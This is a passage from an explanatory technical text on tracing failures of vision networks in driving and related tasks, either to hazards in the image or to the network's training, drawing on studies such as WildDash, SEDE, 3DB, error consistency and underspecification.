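| Cluster | Impact before (%) | p before | Impact after (%) | p after |
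|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −22.6 | 0.0028 | −15.5 | 0.0588 |
| Coverage | −46.6 | 0.0002 | −21.0 | 0.0008 |
| Distortion | 0.0 | 0.0967 | 0.0 | 0.0914 |
| Hood | −8.8 | 0.0694 | −6.3 | 0.0191 |
| Occlusion | −3.3 | 0.0202 | −2.6 | 0.1165 |
| Overexposure | −15.7 | 0.0060 | −6.7 | 0.0595 |
| Particles | −30.0 | 0.0007 | −14.8 | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | −28.7 | 0.0015 | −26.3 | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | −28.4 | 0.0003 | −11.0 | 0.0057 |
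| Variations | −12.3 | 0.1502 | −6.1 | 0.1115 |

Distortion and variations had no significant effect on either version, but the test could easily have missed a real effect because only 0.1% of WildDash 2 frames (about 5) have severe distortion and 0.5% (about 25) have severe variations. The paper names these two as the only exceptions for the first network, though the p-value for the bonnet is also above the significance threshold. Zendel and colleagues report that some individual classes show a significant effect where the average does not.

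After fine-tuning, every impact that had not been zero became smaller. The impact of underexposure fell from 28.4% to 11.0%, while that of the windscreen cluster hardly changed. The test frames and labels were the same and only the weights had changed, so an impact score depends on the network as well as the hazard. Of the seven clusters that had been significant, only coverage, windscreen and underexposure remained so, while hood became significant for the first time. Particles were no longer significant (p = 0.0595), possibly because only 1.9% of frames have severe particles. A 14.8% loss in fog, rain and snow would still worry a car maker.

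### How assignments go wrong

According to WildDash's leaderboard, an impact of −10% for blur means an expected loss of 10% compared with a similar image without noticeable blur. But the score comes from comparing different images, and the blurred ones may also differ from the others in light, weather, road and country. This interpretation holds only if none of these differences affects the score.

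The most common problem is that hazards occur together. Suppose a test set has 400 frames, and the network fails on 40% of dark frames and 10% of daylight frames, whether or not it is raining.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 24 of 240 fail (10%) | 2 of 20 fail (10%) |
| Dark | 24 of 60 fail (40%) | 32 of 80 fail (40%) |
| All frames | 48 of 300 fail (16%) | 34 of 100 fail (34%) |

Rain has no effect on the failure rate in this example. Comparing only the bottom row would suggest that rain doubles it, because most of the rainy frames happen to be dark.

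Comparing dark rainy frames with dark dry ones separates the effect of rain from that of darkness, but there are too few images to do this for every combination of conditions. Ten clusters at three severities each give 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations, nearly twelve times the number of frames in WildDash 2. A statistical model can estimate all ten effects from fewer images if it assumes that they add up. But rain at night may be worse than the separate effects of rain and darkness added together, because headlamps reflect off the wet road.

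A factor that accompanies a hazard may not be visible in the image. The 2018 network scored 19.6 on tunnel scenes and 31.3 on city scenes. Zendel and colleagues attributed the low tunnel score to poor light, uniform surfaces and the rarity of tunnels in the training images. The catalogue has rows for poor light and uniform surfaces, but rarity is a property of the training set and cannot be seen in a tunnel picture. A tester who has only the ten labels will count some of the effect of rarity as underexposure.

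A single visible effect can also have several causes. The blur cluster covers motion, poor focus and compression, which call for a shorter exposure, a better lens setting and a less compressed video respectively. The catalogue lists blur from a fast-moving camera under the observer and blur from fast-moving particles under the medium. Someone labelling a picture can see that it is blurred but not why. WildDash frames come from other people's dashcams, so nobody can go back and check the camera. A failed test can therefore be traced to a cluster, but not to a single catalogue entry.

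Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the damage themselves, so that they know the cause. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) describes tests of models that process pictures and text together, using road scenes with seven separate kinds of artificial damage, including Gaussian blur (an even smearing that resembles poor focus), motion blur and JPEG compression. The cause is also known in other tests that alter one image property at a time.

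The human labels may be unreliable. The WildDash 2 team used them to train image classifiers to recognise each hazard. The blur classifier agreed with the labels on 53% of 1,061 frames, while answering "none" every time would have agreed on 51%. The classifier may be poor, or people may draw the line between sharp and slightly blurred in different places. The classifiers for six other clusters, including overexposure and occlusion, still helped find candidate frames and cut the manual effort roughly tenfold.

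Some clusters don't describe a physical condition. "Variations" covers unusual vehicles and clothing, and what counts as unusual depends on the collection of images. Auto rickshaws are rare in pictures of German streets but common in pictures of Indian ones, so a network trained in Delhi might handle them easily and fail on a German caravan. An engineer who assigns a failure to "variations" is saying that the network saw too few examples of something in training, even though the label appears to describe the image.

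Failures also occur where no label applies. The 2018 network scored 52.3 on validation images from Mapillary Vistas and 29.8 on the WildDash benchmark. Among frames labelled "none" for a given hazard, its best score was 32.9, on frames without a visible bonnet, so most of the loss remains when any one hazard is absent. Part of that loss may come from other hazards, because the team chose videos that contained at least one, and a frame without blur may still have snow. The rest may come from unfamiliar roads and cameras, or from learned features that work on Mapillary images but not on WildDash images. Ten labels per frame are not enough to separate these explanations.

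Newer benchmarks with hazard labels do not always help assign failures to catalogue entries, because "hazard" can mean a danger in traffic rather than a condition that makes an image hard to read. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), for example, uses 500 road images from Bangladesh to test whether a model recognises dangerous situations. It treats simple accuracy as a secondary measure because 445 of the images contain a major hazard, so a model that always reported one would be right on 89% of them.

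Many labelled images cause no failure, and which ones do depends on the network. WildDash's leaderboard lists two networks with almost the same overall score, 27.8% and 27.4%. Both lose 39% on the windscreen cluster, but for particles in the air, one loses 22% and the other 42% on the same labelled frames.

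## Changing the image to test a suspected cause

To test whether glare caused a network to miss a pedestrian, an engineer can remove the glare from the image and run the same network again. If the network now detects the pedestrian, and only the glare has changed, then removing the glare ended the failure. This is an intervention on a single image. Comparing labelled images cannot show that glare caused one particular miss.

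Engineers can't retake a street photograph with only the sunlight changed, so they have to make the altered image themselves. They can edit the photograph or rebuild the scene in a simulator, where they can set properties such as the position of a lamp or the angle of a head. Either way, they need a suspected cause first, because a photograph has too many properties to test them all.

### Finding a suspect

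Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built Barlow, a tool that looks for visual attributes associated with failure. They tried it on a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories. A second network, trained to resist small adversarial changes, turns each photograph into a list of feature values. For each category, Barlow picks the 20 features most informative about whether the tested network was right. It then builds a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those features, to separate failures from successes. To interpret a feature, people look at the photographs in which it is strongest, heatmaps of the area it responds to, and copies of the photographs altered to strengthen it.

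The tested network misclassified 30.9% of the purse photographs. The error rate was 41.8% where a feature that responded to buckles was weak, and the team's other figures imply about 21% for the rest. Of the photographs that the network labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, 20.9% showed something else. This share rose to 31.8% where a feature for dog collars was weak.

A missing buckle is easy to understand, but like a glare label, it may only be correlated with the failure. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer or hang from someone's shoulder, and any of these differences could be causing the network's errors. Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and leave causal studies to future work. People also did not always understand the features. Of 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft who each tried the tool on two groups of images, 10 could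 describe the features of both groups. Some features mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

Engineers can also sort failing images into groups and look for what the images in each group have in common. Such groups are hard to check because nobody knows the true causes of the failures. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* by causing the failures themselves. They took images that a network had handled correctly and made it fail by adding one of nine changes: a hand over the face, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses, noise, blur, darkness, a shrunken picture in a black frame, or an unexpected object such as a washing machine on the back seat. Since the network was right about the original image, undoing the change is certain to end the failure.

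The team mixed these images with the networks' ordinary failures and tested 99 combinations of grouping methods on six networks, whose tasks ranged from detecting drowsiness to steering. In the purest result, an average of 94.9% of the images in a group had the same cause. This average was 100% for a network that follows a driver's gaze and 79% for one that detects children left in cars. The team counted a cause as found if at least 90% of the images in some group had that cause. The best combinations found 96.7% of the causes on average.

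The networks' ordinary failures were harder to explain. For three networks that work on simulated images, the team identified settings that probably made an image difficult, but they could not match every failing image to one. They suspect that some failures come from shadows, which depend on the combination of the light's direction, its strength and the angle of the head. Other images matched several settings. Of the drowsiness detector's 283 failures, 279 had an unrealistic eye, with the pupil mostly behind an eyelid, and 192 had an eye close to the borderline between open and closed. At least 188 therefore had both problems, and the team could not tell from the groups alone which one mattered.

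### From failing photographs to a rule

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) present a method called SEDE in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*. They worked with IEE Sensing, which develops sensors for car interiors, on three networks that analyse a driver's face. Two sort the pose of the head into nine classes, such as "turned left", and the third locates 27 points on the face. Engineers train these networks first on simulated images and then on real photographs, and test them on other real photographs. Every simulated image comes with the numbers that produced it, such as the angle of the head and the position of the lamp, and SEDE uses those numbers to describe failures on photographs.

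SEDE first groups the photographs on which the network failed by the similarity of their heatmaps, which show how much each of the network's internal units contributed to the output. The assumption is that the network failed on all the photographs in a group for the same reason. The three networks produced 31 groups. Attaoui and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SEDE, later found that heatmaps are a weak basis for grouping when a change such as blur or darkness affects the whole image. A heatmap shows which part of the picture drove the output, and this can differ between two equally blurred faces.

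SEDE then uses genetic algorithms to find simulator settings for each group. These algorithms start with a set of 25 candidates, mix and alter them, and keep the ones that do best. One search looks for varied simulated images whose heatmaps resemble those of the group. Another looks for similar images on which the network fails. A last search takes each failing image and looks for one with nearly the same settings on which the network succeeds, so that the pairs show where success turns into failure. The initial search alone took 40 hours with the simpler of the two simulators, which needs 20 seconds per image, and 200 hours with the more detailed one, which needs 100 seconds.

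Finally, a program called PART compares the settings of the failing and the passing images and produces a list of rules. An engineer reads the list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies. In the published example, "turn" is how far the head is rotated to one side:

1. If the turn is above 50.34°, the network fails.
2. If the turn is below 13.34°, the network is right.
3. If the tilt is above 60° and the turn above 30°, the network fails.
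4. If the tilt is 60° or less, the network is right.
5. In all other cases, the network fails.

The network fails when the head is turned more than 50.34°, and at turns between 13.34° and 50.34° it fails only if the tilt exceeds 60°. PART leaves out any setting that failing and passing images share, such as all the heads looking up by more than 10°. SEDE adds these settings back to help engineers recognise the situation, but they don't explain why some images fail, because the network also succeeded on images that had them.

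To test the rules, the team generated 500 new simulated images for each one. They also used the rules to make extra training images.

| Network | Rules | Right on random simulated images | Right on images that fit a rule | Right on photographs, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 51.7%, 56.2% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 51.0%, 69.7% |
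| Points on the face | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 80.1%, 86.1% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, the network did significantly worse on images that fit the rule than on random ones. Retraining on extra images that fit the rules improved results on real photographs by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Retraining on the same number of randomly generated images improved one network by 4.5 points and made the other two worse, so the rules described weaknesses that also affected performance outside the simulator. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team trained three versions each time and kept the one that did best on the test photographs. The 500 test photographs for head pose also all show the same person.

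The network is more likely to fail on images that fit a rule, but it does not always fail on them. For 11 of the 17 head-pose rules, it was still right on more than half of the images that fit. Whether it fails on a given one of these images must depend on some factor that is not in the rule.

The method produced no rule for five of the 31 groups. For four of them, the search found no simulated image close enough to the photographs. For the fifth, it found no simulated image on which the network failed, possibly because the people in the photographs wore jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. The simulator's 13 or 23 adjustable settings limit what anyone can find with it, as the parameters in a hazard catalogue do.

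SEDE also never changes the failing photograph. It varies simulated images that the network represents similarly to the photograph, and the engineer infers that the same change would have prevented the original failure. If the network represents them similarly for the wrong reason, SEDE's rule will be accurate in the simulator but explain the original failure incorrectly.

### Rendering one change at a time

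Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing a single change with an earlier tool, *3DB*. They rendered three-dimensional models of everyday objects and varied the objects' position, surface or background. They tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that correctly labelled 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

One investigation began with a coffee mug, which the classifier recognised less often when the inside was visible. The mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, so the team suspected that the classifier was relying on the coffee. They filled the mug model with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and compared the classifier's answers from the same viewpoint. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, while adding water moved its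 answers towards "bucket" and adding milk moved them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One author went from the guess to this result in less than a day.

The mug's shape, position and background stayed the same, so the liquid must have changed the classifier's answer. Anyone can understand this cause, but an expert in optics would not have listed it as a hazard, because milk does not make a mug harder to see. Anticipating it would require knowing which pictures the classifier was trained on.

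Leclerc and colleagues checked whether their simulated results held for real objects. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt the scenes in a studio and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. Random guessing would have matched half the time, because half of the chosen scenes were failures. The results matched less often for metal objects such as a hammer than for a bowl or a sandal, perhaps because reflections are hard to simulate.

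### Editing photographs with generative models

Rendering requires a three-dimensional model of everything in the scene, which a developer rarely has for a photograph taken on the road. Newer methods edit the photograph directly with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description.

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Gen4Seg. One model writes a description of a photograph, another changes a single attribute in the text, such as the colour of a horse, and a diffusion model edits the picture to match. The system can change an object's colour or material, move or resize an object and fill in the background, or change the weather or style of the whole picture. Because it tracks the object's outline, the researchers can reuse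 the human labels of the original photograph.

One study tested 13 segmentation networks on two sets of edited photographs. Open-vocabulary networks, which accept any class name as text and learn from far larger datasets, were no more robust to changes in size and position than conventional ones. Two common training methods, cutting patches out of training images and pasting in patches from other images, gave little protection against changes in appearance.

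Yin and colleagues found that existing editing methods often change more than they should. Changing the colour of an object, for example, may also alter details around it. They call this "edits leakage" and warn that it makes tests unreliable, because segmentation can react to any change in the pixels. Their system therefore uses a mask to steer the edit towards the right area, then discards poor images. It also uses another segmentation network to exclude damaged regions from the evaluation. If that network has the same weakness as the one under test, however, it could remove the failures that the researchers are looking for.

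An edit can also fail to make the intended change. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) notes that text alone is often too imprecise for reasoning about what would have happened in a changed image. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives an example of making a face look older, where the description of the original picture determines whether the word "aged" or "old" works. If the network still fails on an edited picture, the engineer has to check that the edit worked before ruling out the suspected cause.

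Pushing harder for a change brings the opposite problem, because the edited images can become unrealistic. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two methods of adding a smile to a face. The older one produced glowing teeth. When the researchers pushed it until every edit flipped the result, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose above 24, and they concluded that its output had collapsed. The newer method's images stayed realistic. If glowing teeth change a network's answer, an engineer learns very little about how smiles affect it.

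In the studies described so far, a person names the change before making it. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) instead starts with images that a model cannot handle competently because of altered brightness, contrast or saturation, added noise, coarse pixels or an anomaly in one area. For each one, it generates a similar image that the model can handle. An engineer then has to compare the two images and describe the difference.

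### When several changes end the same failure

If an engineer removes the glare perfectly and the network then finds the pedestrian, she has shown that the glare made a difference, but other changes may also have ended the failure. Run A of the toy detector, which missed the pedestrian in low sun, finds her again once the clothing detail d rises from 0.2 to above about 0.54. Removing the glare achieves that, but a shorter exposure or a coat with a bolder pattern might too. The hazard catalogue lists these under the light source, the camera's electronics and the object, respectively. Each change would pass the test, and the engineer will probably report whichever she tries first. All three restore the pattern run A relies on, and that pattern depends on run A's weights.

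Causes also combine. By SEDE's example rule, a head with a turn of 55° and a tilt of 65° makes the network fail. An engineer who tests one suspect at a time would get these results:

| Turn | Tilt | Result according to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 55° | 65° | Fails |
| 45° | 65° | Fails |
| 55° | 55° | Fails |
| 45° | 55° | Right |

Changing only the turn or only the tilt by 10° does not help, so she might wrongly rule out both. This is not a rare case. In 20 of the 26 groups that SEDE explained, at least a quarter of the settings varied much less than in random images, which Fahmy and colleagues take as a sign that failure needs a particular combination of settings. The classifier in the 3DB study usually recognised an orange at double size, but not in one sunlit mountain scene. The simpler of SEDE's simulators has 78 possible pairs of settings and the more detailed one has 253, not counting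 combinations of three.

Even in a simulator, changing one thing can change others. Leclerc and colleagues placed the mug in 408 surroundings and found that the classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst with indoor and city scenes. They suggest that clutter is the cause, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. However, their method also uses the surroundings to light the object, so each new background changed the light on the mug. Separating the two effects would require changing the background while keeping the light constant.

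### How far a readable rule goes

These experiments still give considerable support to people who look for physical causes. An engineer can check a rule about the angle of a driver's head with a camera and a volunteer. She can also estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far, which ISO 21448 calls for in judging risk, and collect more pictures of that kind. She can't do any of this with a heatmap or a list of weights.

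An expert who knew nothing about the network could also have found part of SEDE's example. When a head turns past 50°, one eye is barely visible, so the image contains less information, and applying the HAZOP guideword "more" to the head's rotation would have led to the same hazard. The expert could not have predicted the figure of 50.34°, or that a tilt of 60° would matter only at some angles. The decimals mean little, though, because PART learned each rule from at most 50 images.

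SEDE derived the thresholds from one network. That network's heatmaps determined the groups, its successes and failures guided the searches, and PART learned from its results. Fahmy and colleagues trained two networks for the same head-pose task and tested them on photographs of the same person, but none of their five experiments tries one network's rules on the other. The two simulators also do not have the same settings. It remains unknown whether a head turned past 50° would make both networks fail.

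## Changing the network while keeping the image fixed

An engineer can test whether a head turned past 50° also makes a second network fail by running both networks on the same photographs and comparing their failures. The second network may differ only in the random start of its training run, or also in its training data or its architecture, meaning the way its units connect. As with runs A and B of the toy detector, a failure that occurs in only some networks must depend partly on the weights. A failure that occurs in every network seems to come from the image. The fine-tuning experiment on WildDash 2 compared networks in this way, but it scored groups of images rather than individual ones.

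Two detectors that each miss 100 of 1,000 pedestrians may miss the same 100 people or entirely different ones, so total scores are not enough for this comparison. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that two of several training runs of a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, had the same score on 1,000 test items but gave different results on 17 of them.

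### Measuring whether two systems fail on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Two systems agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their failures are unrelated, they will still agree on some images by chance:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

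κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two systems fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different images.

Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of images. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 950 images out of 1,000, κ = (0.95 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.72. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.72 is what would result if one network copied the other's outcome on 72% of the images and was right or wrong at random, at its usual rate, on the rest.

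Unequal accuracies limit κ. If one network is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, they must disagree on at least 20%. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.725, so κ cannot exceed (0.80 − 0.725)/0.275 = 0.27, even if the weaker network gets wrong every image that the stronger one does. Small test sets also make κ unreliable. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. They then recalculated published comparisons between 52 networks and human observers. The gap between networks and people remained, but many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

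### Networks, people and the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters and were then the standard design for vision. The human data came from earlier experiments in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Some pictures were ordinary photographs. Others were line drawings, black silhouettes, or pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another.

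The networks agreed closely with one another. The highest κ was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from a different design family. Chance probably inflated this figure, because it was the best of many pairs and the test had only 160 line drawings. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports the consistency between networks in that experiment as 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67, depending on the type of altered picture.

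People did not fail on the same pictures as the networks. For the pictures with mixed shapes and surfaces, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which covers many types and strengths of image distortion, also found that people agreed with each other more than with almost all of the models.

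If the networks had failed because the pictures had lost the necessary information, people should have struggled with the same pictures. The low κ between people and networks therefore suggests that many of the networks' shared failures come from the way they process images. A physical cause is still possible, because blur or low contrast may impair a network more than a person.

### Images that every network gets right or wrong

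Meding and colleagues tested how far agreement between networks depends on the way they are trained. They started from ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, including the random start, the order of the training images, the learning rate, the optimisation procedure and the architecture. They compared 13 of the resulting networks on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and found a κ of about 0.7 for every kind of change. Changing the architecture altered the pattern of failures hardly more than random variation in the hardware did.

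All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. On the remaining 37.5%, some were right and others wrong. The networks averaged 69.05% accuracy. If their failures had been independent and all photographs equally hard, all 13 would have been right on about 0.6905¹³ = 0.8% of the photographs, and almost never all wrong. The photographs clearly differ in difficulty, and the networks largely agree on which ones are hard.

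The team then tested 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible. These included a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another instead of scanning it with small filters, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images together with text. At least 10 of the 11 networks were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

Every network fails on some photographs because their labels are wrong. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation photographs have label errors, but they found that these errors accounted for only a small part of the failures shared by all the networks.

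When Meding and colleagues removed the photographs on which all 11 networks agreed, κ fell sharply and approached zero for many pairs of networks. Networks therefore differ greatly in which photographs of middling difficulty they get wrong. But part of the drop follows from the selection. With only two networks, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreement, and with 11 the effect is weaker but still present. Meding and colleagues correctly point out that pairs could still have agreed on the remaining photographs, but this does not show how much of the drop is due to the networks.

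The experiment also produced good evidence for the hazard catalogue. The team showed people pairs of photographs, one that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, and asked which would be easier for a network. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So people with no experience of machine learning can often recognise a hard image without knowing any network's weights. But the pairs came from the two extremes of difficulty, and a catalogue requires naming the property that makes a photograph hard, which is more demanding than recognising that it is hard.

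### Training runs that look the same on ordinary tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test images. Developers usually choose a network by its score on such images, so the choice between networks with equal scores is arbitrary, even though they may behave very differently in new conditions.

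The team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes all the random choices in a training run. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and the random starting values for fine-tuning. They tested every version on ordinary photographs, on the same photographs with the highest of five levels of artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points, in brackets.

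| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The runs scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread of ResNet-50's scores was more than 20 times as large on coarsely pixelated ones. A run's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones, nor did its score on one kind of damage reliably predict its score on another. Finding the run that coped best with motion blur would therefore have required testing on motion blur.

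The table also supports the physical view. With coarse pixels, ResNet-50 lost an average of 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was only 2.4. Most of that loss was common to all the runs. Listing coarse pixels as a hazard would have correctly predicted a loss in every run, though not its exact size.

On ObjectNet, the runs' accuracies differed more than if errors had fallen among them at random (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but on ordinary photographs they did not (p = 0.203). Two runs of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16.0% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. These percentages include images that both runs got wrong in different ways, which count as agreement under κ, so they overstate how often one run was right and the other wrong.

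D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Performance varied more between versions on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A new camera is a physical change in how the image is made, and a hazard catalogue can list it, but how much it affected performance depended on the training run.

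Newer detectors vary very little between runs when trained on a large collection of images. *Order Matters* (2026) reports results for four detector designs, each trained three times on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs. They scored around 50, with standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 points. Training on a handful of examples can be much less stable. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes adapting a vision-language model to several detection tasks with so few examples, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 28% of the mean score. Three runs on pictures of lacrosse scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. Picard also found that, even when the spread between seeds is small, it is surprisingly easy to find one that does much better or worse than average. However, a stable average does not show that the same images fail in each run.

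### How much of the variation lies between images

Suppose an engineer trains a detector ten times and tests each trained version on the same 1,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. All ten versions fail on 50 of the images, five fail on each of another 100, and none fail on the remaining 850. Of the 10,000 results, 50 × 10 + 100 × 5 = 1,000 are failures, a rate of 0.1. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the variance of the results is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

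Part of this variance comes from differences between images, because some fail more often than the average of 0.1:

(50 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.4² + 850 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = 0.065

The rest comes from differences between runs on the same image. Only the 100 unstable images contribute, and each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

100 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.025

Of the variance, 72% lies between images and 28% between runs. If each run fails on exactly 50 of the unstable images, all ten runs have an accuracy of 90% and would seem interchangeable if compared only by their scores.

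These shares are related to error consistency. Suppose the engineer trains two more runs, and each has an even chance of failing on each unstable image, independently of the other. They will agree on the 900 stable images and about half of the others, or about 950, which gives κ = 0.72, as calculated above. This equals the share of variance between images, as it does whenever runs have the same accuracy and differ from one another only by chance. The κ of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found therefore suggests that roughly 70% of the variance in their networks' failures lay between images.

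Now suppose that people have labelled 200 of the images "glare". These include all 50 constant failures and 50 of the 100 unstable images. The failure rate is (50 + 25)/200 = 0.375 with the label and 25/800 = 0.031 without it. The variance that the label explains is:

0.2 × (0.375 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.031 − 0.1)² = 0.019

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glare label | 0.019 | 21% |
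| Other differences between images | 0.046 | 51% |
| Differences between runs on the same image | 0.025 | 28% |

The glare label covers every constant failure, and images with the label fail 12 times as often as the others. Yet it explains only 21% of the variance, partly because half of the images with glare never fail. The images account for 72% of the variance, so attributing that whole share to glare would overstate its contribution by a factor of more than three. Evidence that the image causes failures does not establish that a listed hazard causes them.

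More labels might explain some of the other 51%. For example, the glare may be harmful only when the pedestrian is far away, and the catalogue also has entries for distance. But the 51% could also depend on image content that has no entry. Adding labels can't explain the remaining 28%, because an image has the same labels in every run.

The image can still influence how much the training run matters, since the unstable failures in this example all occur on the same 100 images. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) reports that three large vision networks, including CLIP, disagree about which pictures resemble each other in patterns that researchers can predict from a single network. An engineer might therefore be able to identify the images on which another training run could give a different result, even if she cannot predict the result.

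### Detectors and vision-language models

Most early experiments used classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. A detector has to find every object in a scene, so it can be right about a car and wrong about the pedestrian beside it. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors object by object on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting missed objects and false alarms as errors.

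The detector YOLOv8n was right on 80.6% of the items. When it was tested alongside four detectors of different designs, including a transformer, at least one of the five was right on 95.6% of the items, and all five were right on 62.8%. All five were wrong on 4.4%, and the outcome for the remaining 32.8% depended on which detector the car used. For those items, a tester who knew only what was in the scene could not have predicted whether the car would get it right.

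The overlap between two detectors varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a κ of about 0.7 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which belong to the same family, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for FCOS and SSD, which have different designs. This apparent effect of design is much larger than the one Meding and colleagues found for classifiers. However, Nagao and Machida compared whole detectors, so their results cannot show whether design or some other difference was responsible.

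*HiBug2* (2025) seems to point the other way. The researchers grouped images by their visible attributes and looked for the groups on which each of four detectors did worst. One of the detectors, ViTDet-L, is built on a vision transformer. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average across detectors, which the researchers attribute to difficulties inherent in the task.

The results are compatible because HiBug2 compares groups, while Nagao and Machida compare individual objects. If two detectors each miss half of the pedestrians in black coats at night, that group will be among the worst for both, even if the detectors never miss the same person. A hazard catalogue also describes groups, so it can't identify which individual objects a particular detector will miss.

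*FailBench* (2026) compares 13 vision-language models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. For each pair, it divides the number of samples both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This overlap averages only 0.28. By chance alone, two models that each erred independently on 30% of the samples would have an expected overlap of 0.09/0.51, or 0.18. The highest overlap, 0.82, was between two models that reported failure almost regardless of what the footage showed. This shared bias led them to make the same errors on successful attempts, so the footage need not have been difficult to judge.

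Whether a failure appears to be shared across models can also depend on the model used to search for it. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) used one model to write questions that would expose weaknesses in others. With a small questioner, recognising the elements of a computer screen looked like a weakness of only some models, and one mid-sized model had a failure rate of 23.5%. With a larger questioner, the same skill was hard for every model tested, and that model's failure rate rose to 50.0%.

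### Two explanations for shared failures

Someone who believes that hazards belong to images can point to the failures that all the networks shared. The networks failed on the same photographs even when the seed, training procedure and architecture changed, and people could often tell which photographs these were. When a failure persists through these changes, it is reasonable to look for its cause in the image, which stayed the same.

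But most of the classifiers learned from the same photographs with the same labels, so the image may not be the only thing that has stayed the same. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a network does better on its training data by relying on the wrong thing. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Training on such pictures encourages any network to rely on the ink, so many networks may misjudge the same unmarked tumour. Their shared error would then look like a problem with the picture, although it comes from the training data. A shared reliance on surface texture would have the same effect.

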